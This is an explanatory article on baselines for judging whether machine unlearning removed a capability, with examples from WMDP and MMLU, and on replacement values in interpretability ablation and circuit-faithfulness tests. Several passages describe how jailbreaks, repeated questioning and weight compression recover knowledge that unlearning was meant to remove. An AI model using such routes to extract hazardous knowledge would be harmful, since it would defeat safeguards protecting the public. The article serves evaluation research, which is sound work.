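# Choice of reference baseline in measuring whether unlearning removed a model capability

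## What is compared with what when a capability is said to be removed

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge or a chosen capability and keeps the rest. A capability here means what the model can do or answer with proper prompting or light fine-tuning (brief further training), as distinct from what it does by default. A claim that a capability has been removed is a comparison, even when the report gives a single number. It means that the model's test score has fallen towards a baseline, such as the score expected from guessing or the score of a model whose training data never contained the material.

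Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a model do, face the same choice of baseline when they switch a part off. The part has no natural "off" state, so they have to decide what to put in its place. Two teams can therefore run the same experiment with different baselines and publish different percentages.

### What unlearning is for

Unlearning grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, and *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces most early work to the case in which a company has already trained a model on that data. The data whose influence should be removed is called the forget set, and the data on which behaviour should stay the same is called the retain set. The surest way to remove the influence is to train a new model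 on the retain set alone. This is too expensive for large models, so unlearning methods adjust the existing model to approximate the retrained one.

Safety researchers adopted unlearning for a different purpose. Developers mostly train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users get around the refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model without the hazardous knowledge is inherently safer, since even a successful jailbreak could not extract it. Their argument is mainly about companies that keep their models on their own servers. Such a company could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to vetted virologists and security professionals.

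The forget set in this work is a sample of a subject, such as biology papers or documents from GitHub, rather than a list of records as in the privacy case. Triantafillou and colleagues propose the term "untraining" for undoing the effect of the listed examples and "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour that the examples represent. In their illustration, the forget set holds two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three shapes still classifies circles correctly, because many other circles remain in its data, but it fails on the star. A model retrained without any circles or stars fails on both. The same forget set therefore gives two reference models with different scores, and a researcher has to choose between them before measuring anything.

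### Removal and suppression

A low score can have more than one cause. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes removal, which takes the effect of training data out of the model, from suppression, which keeps certain content out of its outputs. Neither guarantees the other. A model may still encode a phone number that a filter stops it from printing, and a model retrained without that number may still produce it because it learned the pattern from other phone numbers. Developers can also apply suppression in more places than removal. *SoK* (2025), an overview of the field, lists the prompt, the model's internal state and the output probabilities.

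Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for results that come close to retraining without the forget set. In their view, lowering a hazardous-knowledge score shows that a method suppressed a capability, but doesn't show that the resulting model is equivalent to a retrained one. The dispute is partly about terminology, but their demand that researchers name the reference model behind each claim matters for measurement.

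In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made image classifiers forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. One method, which retrains the network on the forgotten images with random labels, took accuracy on that class from 94.0% to 0%. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations, still identified the class 92.5% of the time. A probe of a network retrained without the class reached 77.4%, because general visual features are enough to pick out most of the images. Only about 15 points of the first probe's success can therefore count as left over, although the 92.5% alone would suggest that the method suppressed the capability and removed hardly any of it.

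When the paper tested unlearning on one of CIFAR-100's hundred classes, the probe scored 79.0% on the unlearned network and 85.2% on the retrained one, so the comparison showed no leftover capability. Comparing the probe's score only with chance would have badly overstated how much of the capability survived. The CIFAR-10 results and further tests still support the paper's general conclusion that many methods mainly detach the output layer from features that survive. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after restoring "forgotten" classes by steering internal features in most of the 12 image-classification methods it covers.

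The two categories can also overlap. In a small network whose feature contributions are all known, *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) traces how training the other outputs can weaken a feature's internal representation even when the loss omits that feature's own output.

### The residual stream, the loss and ablation

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token through a series of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer holds attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and an MLP block, a small network that processes each position on its own. These components do not overwrite the stream. Each reads it, computes an output and adds the output to it, so that at the end

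$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_n$$

where $x_0$ is the token's starting vector and $a_i$ is the output, or activation, of component $i$. A last step turns $x_{\text{final}}$ into a probability for every possible next token.

Cross-entropy loss measures how good a model's next-token probabilities are. For one token it is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.00. The loss is usually reported as an average over many tokens. Training lowers it, while gradient ascent, a crude unlearning method, raises it on the forget set.

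Ablation tests what a component contributes. The researcher runs the model on an input, replaces the component's output $a_i$ with a value $r$ that should carry no information about that input, lets the later layers compute from the altered stream, and records how much the loss or accuracy changes. The baseline here is the replacement value $r$. Because components add their outputs to the stream, the replacement directly changes the stream by $r - a_i$, and the experiment measures the effect of that change.

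Suppose an attention head usually writes about 10 along some direction and writes 10.5 on this input. Replacing that value with zero shifts the residual stream by 10.5, while replacing it with the head's average shifts it by 0.5. The later layers were trained on values near 10, so using zero may harm performance for reasons that have little to do with this input. Researchers commonly use zeros, averages, activations from other inputs, and optimised values as replacements.

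Ablation alters one run of a model without changing its weights, whereas unlearning usually changes the weights. For example, CUT, the method in Li and colleagues' preprint, runs the original model on the sentence "You are a novice at" some hazardous topic and on the matching sentence about an expert, then subtracts the expert internal state from the novice one. Fine-tuning moves the model's internal state on forget-set text in the direction of this difference, while a second term in the loss keeps its state on ordinary text close to the original model's.

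### WMDP and MMLU

Most safety work on unlearning measures its results with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is related to dangerous knowledge or leads up to it, but the makers deliberately left out the dangerous knowledge itself. The preprint of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 4,157 questions, while the published version has 3,668, the count also given on Inspect Evals' *WMDP* page. The published version also presents a method called RMU in place of the preprint's CUT. Researchers usually report WMDP scores alongside scores on MMLU, a test of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). Guessing scores 25% on either test.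 A good result is a low WMDP score with an MMLU score that has barely changed, and papers such as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still report both scores.

The companion test shows whether a method has simply damaged the model. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, applied several methods to Llama-3-8B, which initially scored 67.3% on WMDP's biology questions. Gradient ascent lowered that score to 25.1% and RMU lowered it to 27.2%, so gradient ascent did slightly better on WMDP alone. But MMLU accuracy, initially 57.4%, was 55.2% after RMU and 24.8% after gradient ascent, which is about what guessing would produce.

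### The share removed

The baseline enters a second time when someone reads the score. A fall from 70% to 40% means little until one knows how far the score could have been expected to fall. The share removed puts this into a formula:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\text{score before} - \text{score after}}{\text{score before} - \text{baseline score}}$$

It is 0 when nothing has changed and 1 when the score has reached the baseline. The formula also works for loss, which rises with damage, because both differences then change sign.

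In a hypothetical example, unlearning lowers a model's score on a four-option test from 70% to 40%. Measured against chance, which is 25%, it removed 30 of 45 points, or 67% of the capability. But a model that never saw the material might also score 40%, by using general knowledge of biology and ruling out implausible options. Measured against that model, unlearning removed 30 of 30 points, or 100%. A reader using the first baseline would conclude that a third of the capability remains, while a reader using the second would conclude that none does, even though the unlearned model's answers are the same.

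A harsher method that brought the score down to 25% would have removed 100% of the capability when measured against chance, but 150% when measured against the model that never saw the material. A figure above 100% means that the model now does worse than a model that never saw the material, possibly because it is refusing to answer or because its internal states on the topic are scrambled. For the same reason, Yoon and colleagues criticize metrics that treat a lower score as always better.

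The values below come from applying the formula to Li and colleagues' results for Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with chance as the baseline. LLMU, SSD and SCRUB are earlier unlearning methods.

| Method | WMDP biology, after (65.5% before) | Share removed | MMLU, after (58.5% before) | Share of MMLU lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 59.5% | 15% | 45.2% | 40% |
| SSD | 55.2% | 25% | 41.5% | 51% |
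| SCRUB | 45.2% | 50% | 53.7% | 14% |
| CUT | 29.3% | 89% | 57.0% | 4% |

CUT lowered the biology score by 36.2 points and SCRUB by 20.3, so the share of the capability CUT removed is 1.8 times SCRUB's under any baseline, provided both are measured against the same one. Researchers therefore don't need to settle on a baseline to find out which method lowers the score further, but they do need one to judge whether either method lowered it by the right amount. If a Zephyr model that had never seen the biology papers scored 45% (an invented figure), SCRUB would have lowered the score to almost exactly the right level and CUT would have lowered it far too much. The MMLU score is an average over many subjects, so it can obscure large losses in a few of them. CUT's accuracy fell steeply on virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to what it was meant to remove.

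The share is also more sensitive to the baseline when the model knew little to begin with. On the cybersecurity questions, Zephyr-7B started at 42.9%, only 17.9 points above chance, and CUT brought it to 24.9%, a share of 101%. Raising the baseline by five points would increase that share to 140%, but would increase the share on the biology questions only from 89% to 102%.

### What the numbers are used to claim

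The most modest claim is that a component matters, for example that ablating a particular attention head raises the loss on some task. This claim depends on the value that replaces the head's output and on whether equal damage elsewhere in the model would have raised the loss just as much.

The claim that a method removed a capability is larger, and needs both a baseline score and a reason to rule out suppression. Li and colleagues gave two such reasons for CUT. Linear probes recovered the answers at only slightly better than chance, and an automated jailbreak that broke the original Yi-34B model in under 50 steps got gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. The jailbreak test is weak evidence because it used only one prompt from each of the two subjects.

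The most consequential claim is that a model is safe to release, and here the share removed can mislead even with a well-chosen baseline. In the invented example, a method that removed 100% against the model that never saw the material leaves a model that still answers 40% of the questions. Someone with bad intentions can use those answers whether they come from the forget set or from general biology, so the remaining accuracy matters for release as well as the drop. Li and colleagues say that a low WMDP score makes it likely that a model lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but a high score does not prove the model dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine what it knows.

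The low score also has to persist when the model is questioned further. Pan and Wang asked unlearned models to reconsider their answers, without hinting whether they were right. A Llama model unlearned with negative preference optimisation, a more stable method related to gradient ascent, rose from 24.9% to 47.8% on the biology questions. The original model went from 66.9% to 65.5% under the same prompt, so the prompt does not raise scores in general. Measured against chance, the share of the capability removed falls from 100% on the first answer to 44% on the second. The RMU model stayed at about 27%, but it also changed fewer of its answers, which Pan and Wang attribute more to rigidity than to missing knowledge.

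Other routine changes to a model may also undo unlearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that compressing a model's weights to 4 bits each, a common way to make it cheaper to run, defeats existing unlearning methods, and it warns those who rely on unlearning for safety certification. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) judge in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that when a system adds retrieval, memory and tools to a model, tests of the model alone cannot yet establish that a capability was removed.

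## Zero, mean, resampled and optimal values as replacements for an activation

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect replacing an activation with zero to be neutral for the model, even though zero seems the obvious choice for a component with no natural "off" state.

Some notation makes the options easier to compare. Let $A(x)$ be the component's normal output on input $x$, $M(x)$ the model's normal prediction, and $M(x, r)$ its prediction when $r$ replaces $A(x)$. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the reference distribution, meaning the collection of inputs the researcher samples from. The damage done by an ablation is then

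$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(X, r),\, M(X)\big)$$

Li and Janson (2024) use this definition in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* and call $\Delta$ the ablation loss gap. They measure the loss $\mathcal{L}$ against the model's original prediction rather than the true next token, so the intact model has a loss of zero.

### The formulas

Most of the formulas below follow Li and Janson. The last comes from *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024).

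| Replacement | Value written in place of $A(x)$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | How does the model perform when the component writes nothing at all? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$, with $X' \sim \mathcal{D}$ | How much does the model rely on the way the output varies across $\mathcal{D}$? |
| Resample | $A(X')$, with one $X' \sim \mathcal{D}$ drawn independently of $x$ | How much does it matter that the output belongs to this input and not to another? |
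| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is a copy of $x$ with the relevant detail changed | How much does the component contribute by carrying that detail? |
| Counterfactual mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(\pi(X'))]$, with $X' \sim \mathcal{D}$ | How does the model perform when the output stays at its average over the altered inputs? |
| Gaussian noise | $A(x) + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2)$ | How precisely does the model need this output? |
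| Optimal constant | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}}\,\mathcal{L}(M(X,a), M(X))$ | How well could the model do on $\mathcal{D}$ with no information from this component? |
| Peak | $y_k + \epsilon/2$, the midpoint of the fullest bin $[y_k,\, y_k+\epsilon)$ in a histogram of the outputs | How does the model perform when the output stays at its most common value? |

A component has an output at every token position, so Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each position from 20,000 prompts. The prompts varied in length, and at the last position of the longest prompt the mean would have been that prompt's own activation. To keep the mean from identifying the prompt, they used a single mean for all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards.

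Counterfactual ablation needs a matched prompt whose tokens line up with the original's. Such a prompt is easy to write when a researcher only has to swap one name for another, but hard when the detail of interest adds a word. For example, "Paris is not a city in the country of" has one more token than the same sentence without "not", so every activation after that point would come from the wrong word. Li and Janson expect the problem to get worse as researchers move from artificial prompts to ordinary text.

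Unlike the other methods, Gaussian noise is added to the original output rather than replacing it. Causal tracing, a technique for finding where a model stores facts, adds such noise to the tokens that name a subject. In Li and Janson's test on GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the correct answer was 30.6% without noise and 12.3% with it. Replacing the same tokens with a fitted constant lowered it to 8.7%, which suggests that some information about the subject remained after the noise was added. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) avoids this by replacing the output with a value drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation.

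### The mean and the deviation

Any activation can be split into its average over $\mathcal{D}$ and the deviation from that average on the current input:

$$A(x) = \mu + d(x), \qquad \mathbb{E}[d(X)] = 0$$

Mean ablation removes $d(x)$ and keeps $\mu$. Zero ablation removes both. Resampling keeps $\mu$ and swaps $d(x)$ for the deviation from another input. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the output, the average squared change to the residual stream is

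$$\text{zero: } \mu^2 + \sigma^2 \qquad \text{mean: } \sigma^2 \qquad \text{resample: } 2\sigma^2$$

Resampling has twice the figure for the mean because it takes out one deviation and puts in another.

In a hypothetical example with two units, P and Q, and three equally common inputs, the damage to the model equals the squared change in the unit's output.

| | Unit P | Unit Q |
|---|---|---|
| Output on the three inputs | 9.8, 10.0, 10.2 | −2, 0, 2 |
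| Damage under zero ablation | 100.03 | 2.67 |
| Damage under mean ablation | 0.027 | 2.67 |
| Damage under resampling | 0.053 | 5.33 |

Zero ablation makes P look almost 38 times as important as Q, while mean ablation makes Q look 100 times as important as P. The results differ because nearly all of P's output is the constant 10, which zero ablation removes and mean ablation leaves in place. Q's average output is zero, so the two methods have the same effect on it.

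Real models have units like P. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few entries of the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest and hardly depend on the input. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averages 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, while the median entry's magnitude is about 0.2. The researchers set the model's massive activations, at most four of them, to zero in the layer where they first appear. Perplexity on Wikipedia text (the exponential of the average loss) rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same entries to their means removed deviations hundreds of times larger than a typical activation, but perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%.

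The model's performance collapses without these activations, but they carry almost no information about the input. Sun and colleagues describe them as biases, fixed terms that a network adds regardless of the input.

Zero and mean ablation can also disagree about attention heads. The LessWrong post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1* reports that zero-ablating one head cut the strength of an internal feature by 57%, while mean-ablating it raised the strength by 7%. Its author had already partly drafted a write-up describing the head as the feature's source. The post covers only one head and one feature, and its author did not try resampling.

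Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make a similar split for pairs of prompts, one with a true statement and one with a matching false statement. The midpoint $m = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A(x) + A(x')\big)$ is what the two activations share, and the contrast $c = A(x') - A(x)$ carries the difference between true and false. Any replacement value $v$ then amounts to a dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{c}$$

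The dose is 1 for the original activation, −1 for the partner's activation, and 0 at the midpoint, where the true/false signal is gone.

Suppose a neuron gives 11 on the true statement and 9 on the false one. Replacing the 11 with zero gives a dose of −10, which reverses the signal at ten times its normal strength. Replacing the 9 with zero gives a dose of +10, which makes the false signal ten times stronger, so neither ablation removes the signal. Mean ablation does better on average but can also fail to remove the signal on a given pair. If the overall mean is 10 and a pair has activations of 10.6 and 10.2, the dose for the first prompt is −2. In the four language models that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 of the 81 later units that the ablated neurons could affect changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the dose, at least for doses between −1 and 1. The measured effect of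 an ablation therefore depends on a dose that the experimenter did not choose. Their main experiments cover only true/false judgements, read from a single answer token.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson ask a more general question: what is the best performance the model could have achieved on the task without the component? "Without" means that the replacement carries no information about the current input. They call a method total ablation if the replacement is statistically independent of the input, and partial ablation otherwise. Zero, the means, the peak and the optimal constant are total because they are the same for every input, and a resampled value is total because it comes from an unrelated input. Counterfactual ablation is partial because $\pi(x)$ shares most of its words with $x$. Adding noise is also partial.

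Replacing an activation can harm the model in two ways. Deletion removes information about $x$ that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts false information, which may cause the model to process $x$ as if it were some other input $x'$. The false information may also contradict what the remaining components encode about $x$, producing a combination that never occurred in training and can make later activations incoherent.

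An example adapted from Li and Janson shows how much the difference matters. A classifier has two equally common inputs and depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. It gives the correct label a probability of 99%. If the component's information disappears and the model responds sensibly, it gives each label 50%, and the loss against its original prediction is 0.64. If the experimenter inserts the activation from the other input, the model gives 99% to the wrong label, and the loss is 4.50. In the second case the model is confidently wrong, which is seven times as costly as not knowing. (Li and Janson's version has a fully certain classifier, for which the second loss is infinite.)

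Li and Janson consider it too coarse to say, as researchers often do, that the problem with ablation is that it pushes the model out of distribution, into states that never occurred in training. The activations in a layer largely determine one another, so almost any change to one of them creates a combination the model has never produced. Yet many such changes are harmless because later layers respond to the old and new values in the same way. Conversely, the swapped activation in the classifier misleads the later layers even though the model regularly produces that value.

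### The optimal constant

Every total ablation deletes all the information the component carried about the input. If one does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage, $a^*$, and call the method optimal ablation.

They prove that no total ablation has a smaller loss gap. For any constant $a$, let

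$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

be the loss gap when $a$ replaces the component's output on every input. By definition $g(a^*) \le g(a)$ for every $a$. Now take any total ablation, with a replacement $R$ that may be random. Because $R$ is independent of $X$, learning that $R = a$ reveals nothing about which input the model is processing, so the expected loss given $R = a$ is just $g(a)$. Averaging over the possible values of $R$ gives

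$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_R[g(R)] \ge g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

since an average cannot be lower than the smallest value it could contain. The proof breaks down for partial ablations. There a particular replacement value tends to occur with particular inputs, and the expected loss given $R = a$ is no longer an average over all of $\mathcal{D}$.

There is no formula for $a^*$ in a real network. Li and Janson approximate it by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent. An imperfect approximation can only overstate the optimal gap on the data it was fitted to. The mean is optimal in the special case where the later computation is linear in the activation and the loss is a squared distance. Units P and Q above meet these conditions, but the later layers of a transformer are far from linear.

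Peak ablation takes less computation to find a harmless constant. Pochinkov and colleagues suppose that a neuron has a default value, usually zero, and moves away from it when the input contains features the neuron responds to. Like Li and Janson, they attribute the damage from ablation partly to lost information and partly to abnormal values in the residual stream, and they expect abnormality to grow with distance from the default. The mean can be a poor estimate of the default. They found a neuron in RoBERTa with two common nonzero values, and the mean of such a neuron can fall between them, where its output rarely lies. The peak is at least a value the neuron often takes, but it is also associated with one group of inputs, so substituting it can still spoof by falsely signalling that the input belongs to that group.

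When Pochinkov and colleagues ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, the loss rose from 1.89 to 2.35 with peak values, 2.43 with means and 2.49 with zeros. Taking activations from random or machine-generated text raised it to between 4.52 and 5.88, but this is a harsher test than resampling from $\mathcal{D}$ because much of the text was gibberish. In an image model, however, the three constants were statistically indistinguishable, and in RoBERTa with 90% of the neurons ablated, activations from random tokens did the least damage. The three constants often give similar results, which is unsurprising because most attention neurons are centred near zero.

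### The test on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson compared six replacements on indirect object identification, a task in which each prompt names two people and stops just before the name of the one who receives something. If Mary and John are out shopping and Mary hands over an apple, the missing name is "John", and GPT-2 small correctly supplies it. They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks separately. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names in each prompt with other random names.

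| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, zero ablation did nine times as much damage as the optimal constant, resampling did between five and six times as much, and mean ablation did three times as much. Li and Janson argue that the excess is all spoofing, which would make spoofing 89% of the damage under zero ablation and 67% under mean ablation. This follows if total ablations differ only in spoofing, and the objections below are to that assumption.

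The last column compares each method's ranking of the components by importance with the ranking from counterfactual ablation. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the reference because a matched prompt is less likely to conflict with the rest of the model's state. Zero ablation gives a noticeably different ranking (correlation 0.590). Mean ablation and resampling agree with the reference about equally well, although they do different amounts of damage. However, a high correlation shows only agreement with counterfactual ablation, which is itself partial.

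The optimal gap is 88.9% of the counterfactual gap for the median component, but the average optimal gap is about 12% of the average counterfactual gap. The two methods therefore give nearly the same gap for a typical component, and the difference in the averages must come mainly from components with large counterfactual gaps, which tend to be the ones researchers most want to know about.

### Objections to the optimal constant

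The constant is fitted to $\mathcal{D}$, so a different set of prompts would give a different constant, and anything the prompts have in common can survive the ablation. Every prompt in the GPT-2 test calls for a name, so if a component writes "a name comes next" on all of them, replacing its output with the optimal constant could show no damage. The mean over those prompts has the same weakness. To test whether the component helps the model produce names, a researcher would have to use a wider $\mathcal{D}$ or a different replacement.

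For the same reason, the method can understate the importance of a component whose constant output matters. Unit P would have an optimal gap of 0.027, the same as under mean ablation. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B would also appear unimportant, since replacing them with their mean already does almost no damage and the optimal constant can do no worse. Li and Janson can reply that they set out to measure how much the model relies on information about the input, and that these activations carry hardly any. That is a fair answer for someone studying how a model processes its input, but a small optimal gap is not evidence that the component can be removed from the model. A large gap is much stronger evidence that the model needs the component, because it means that no constant could replace it without much damage.

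Fitting the constants also requires computation, though not much for a single head. When researchers look for a circuit, a small set of components that can do a task by itself, the best constants depend on which other parts they have ablated. Li and Janson concede that this rules out search methods that test one connection at a time, because such methods would have to refit the constants at each step.

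More worryingly, the fitted constants may create a mechanism instead of revealing one. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out computations that the model did not previously use for the task, though they think a model is unlikely to have many of these lying dormant for a complex task. A comment under the LessWrong post *weak sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* argues that someone who sets many components to zero or to their means can choose the set so that the errors cancel, and can get almost any result from a very small circuit. The commenter recommends ablating stochastically instead of completely. The comment was not about fitted constants, but they seem to offer more room for errors to cancel. The objection is weaker when a researcher ablates one component at a time, as in the GPT-2 test.

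### The case for zero and the case for resampling

Zero ablation has the advantage of removing everything a component contributes, including its constant output. Zeroing a head's output is equivalent to deleting its contribution from the network, so it is the natural choice for someone who plans to delete the head. It also needs no reference distribution. If a model is trained with dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero, its later layers learn to treat zero as "no information". Li and Janson accept that zero ablation then measures deletion accurately, but they don't recommend retraining a model to achieve this. Retraining changes the model under study, and dropout encourages the model to spread each computation over many redundant components.

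Replacing activations with zero can also make a circuit look better than it is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that zeroing everything outside a circuit also removes the components that suppress the answer, so the circuit can favour the answer more strongly than the intact model does.

The LessWrong post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* says the choice depends on the task. It recommends zero ablation when the circuit includes the mechanism for deciding to output a name, and mean ablation when the circuit picks the right name after the model has decided to output one. A commenter objected that a mean over ordinary web text should work as well as zero in the first case, since "mean ablation" is underspecified unless the dataset is named. An author of the post agreed.

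Resampling is attractive because it inserts only values that the model really produces. The same commenter asked whether anyone would want mean ablation except as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute. The author replied that resampling takes no more compute, because both methods just swap one activation for another, and that a resampled activation biases the model towards one particular wrong answer. But the commenter had meant averaging the model's output over many draws, which does take more compute. If $y$ stands for the replaced activations and $f(x, y)$ for the model's output, this average is $\mathbb{E}_y[f(x, y)]$. The commenter regarded mean ablation, which computes $f(x, \mathbb{E}[y])$, and ordinary resampling, which computes $f(x, y)$ for a single draw, as approximations to it.

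The two-input classifier shows the effect of this averaging. A random draw is harmless half the time and produces a loss of 4.50 the other half, so the average loss under resampling is 2.25. Averaging the model's outputs first gives 50% to each label and a loss of 0.64, the same as with deletion. The commenter's procedure therefore keeps the realistic values and removes the penalty for confident mistakes, at least in this example. However, it needs many runs per input and does not help when the inserted value contradicts the rest of the model's state. Mean ablation needs only one run, but its result depends on how the later layers handle an activation halfway between the two they normally receive.

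The same post includes a real example of this bias, from a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that identifies which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Mean ablation gave an accuracy of 33%, the same as guessing. Resampling gave 0%, because the inserted activation came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards that sport.

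## How far the replacement value changes the reported effect

The accuracies of 33% and 0% for the sports circuit in Pythia 2.8B came from ablating the circuit itself. With either replacement, the model could no longer tell which sport an athlete plays, so both results support the claim that the model needs those components. The circuit's discoverers had also kept the circuit and replaced everything outside it with mean activations, and the circuit could still pick out the sport. When the 2024 study *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* repeated this test with resampled activations, accuracy fell to zero.

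The opposite test measures a circuit's faithfulness, which is how much of the intact model's performance remains when only the circuit is working. Resampling is much harsher here because everything outside the circuit now pushes the output towards the wrong sport. The study does not treat the resulting score of zero as a refutation, since the researchers who found the circuit were looking for where the model recalls the fact and never claimed to have the full circuit. Still, only the claim that the model needs this circuit held up under both replacements. The claim that the circuit is enough held up under one.

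### Nodes, edges and the number of prompts

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification, the task with Mary, John and the apple. The researchers who found it reported a faithfulness of 87%. They compared the difference between the two names' logits (the raw scores a model turns into probabilities) in the isolated circuit with the same difference in the intact model. To isolate the circuit, they replaced the outputs of the parts outside it with their means over prompts with random names.

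The original study described the circuit as a set of edges, or connections between particular heads, but tested it by ablating whole heads. Some heads in the circuit record which word came before the current one, and others copy the right name to the output. The circuit has no direct edge between these two groups, but ablating only the heads outside the circuit leaves that edge working. When the 2024 study also ablated the edges outside the circuit, the average score rose to nearly 150%. The isolated circuit therefore favored the right name more strongly than the whole model did, which made it less faithful to the model than the original test had indicated.

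Replacing means with resampled activations lowered the score when the researchers ablated nodes (p = 0.00001), but made no statistically significant difference when they ablated edges. The same study also tested a circuit in a tiny attention-only transformer that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. For that circuit, switching from resampling to means raised the edge-level score dramatically, which suggests that edge ablation is not always less sensitive to the replacement.

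The faithfulness of the name circuit also kept rising as the researchers averaged over more prompts, and they reproduced the published 87% with only about four prompts per mean. They suspect that the original code divided its prompts among the sentence templates, which would have left few for each mean. They attribute the rise to averaging out information about particular wrong names, which remains in a mean over only a few prompts.

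The formulas for the squared change to the residual stream fit this explanation. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a component's output and the mean comes from $n$ independently drawn prompts, the average squared change is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

If the replacement is the mean activation over $n$ independently sampled prompts, its expected squared difference from the original activation is $(1 + 1/n)\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activation across prompts. This is $2\sigma^2$ with one prompt, the same as for resampling, $1.25\sigma^2$ with four, and $1.01\sigma^2$ with a hundred. Mean ablation over a handful of prompts therefore keeps some of the sampling noise of resampling, and two teams that both report using means may have used noticeably different replacements.

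How the scores are averaged also matters. Let $M$ be the logit difference in the intact model and $F$ the difference in the isolated circuit. The circuit's discoverers divided the average of $F$ by the average of $M$, but the 2024 study describes computing $F/M$ for each prompt and then averaging as more natural. Suppose $M$ is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while $F$ is 3 and 2. Dividing the averages gives 100%, but the two prompts score 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The per-prompt method exposes errors that cancel out when the averages are divided, but it becomes unstable when $M$ is close to zero. Some prompts in the study scored over 10,000%.

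The study lists six such choices and finds that seven earlier works each used a different combination. A difference between two published faithfulness scores may therefore come mostly from these choices rather than from the circuits.

### The replacement used to find the parts

Researchers often choose which components to test with an automatic search, and the search has a replacement value of its own. Many search methods avoid running a separate ablation for every component by estimating its effect from a single gradient:

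$$\text{estimated effect} = \big(r - A(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A}$$

The gradient measures how quickly the loss changes as the component's output changes. Suppose unit P from the earlier example, whose output is always close to 10, gives 10.0 on the original prompt and 10.2 on the counterfactual one. With $A(x)$ and $r$ as before, $r - A(x)$ is 0.2 with the counterfactual value and −10 with zero. The gradient is the same in both cases, so the unit's score is fifty times larger in magnitude with zero. A search with counterfactual values could therefore leave the unit out of the circuit, and the circuit would then fail without it in a later test with zero ablation.

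The 2024 study found a mismatch of this kind in a test of three search methods. An earlier team had tried the methods on two tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had set to carry out a known program, so the right answer was available. That team defined the correct circuit as the edges needed for full performance under zero ablation, but its methods searched with resampled activations. Some of the information the program needs is the same in every input. Resampling leaves that information in place, but zero ablation removes it, so the "correct" circuits contained edges that resampling would not identify as necessary. Two of the methods also ablated nodes, although the answer consisted of edges. All three methods had performed fairly poorly in the original test, but they recovered the circuits perfectly when the 2024 study redefined the correct circuits with resampling and made the two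 methods ablate edges.

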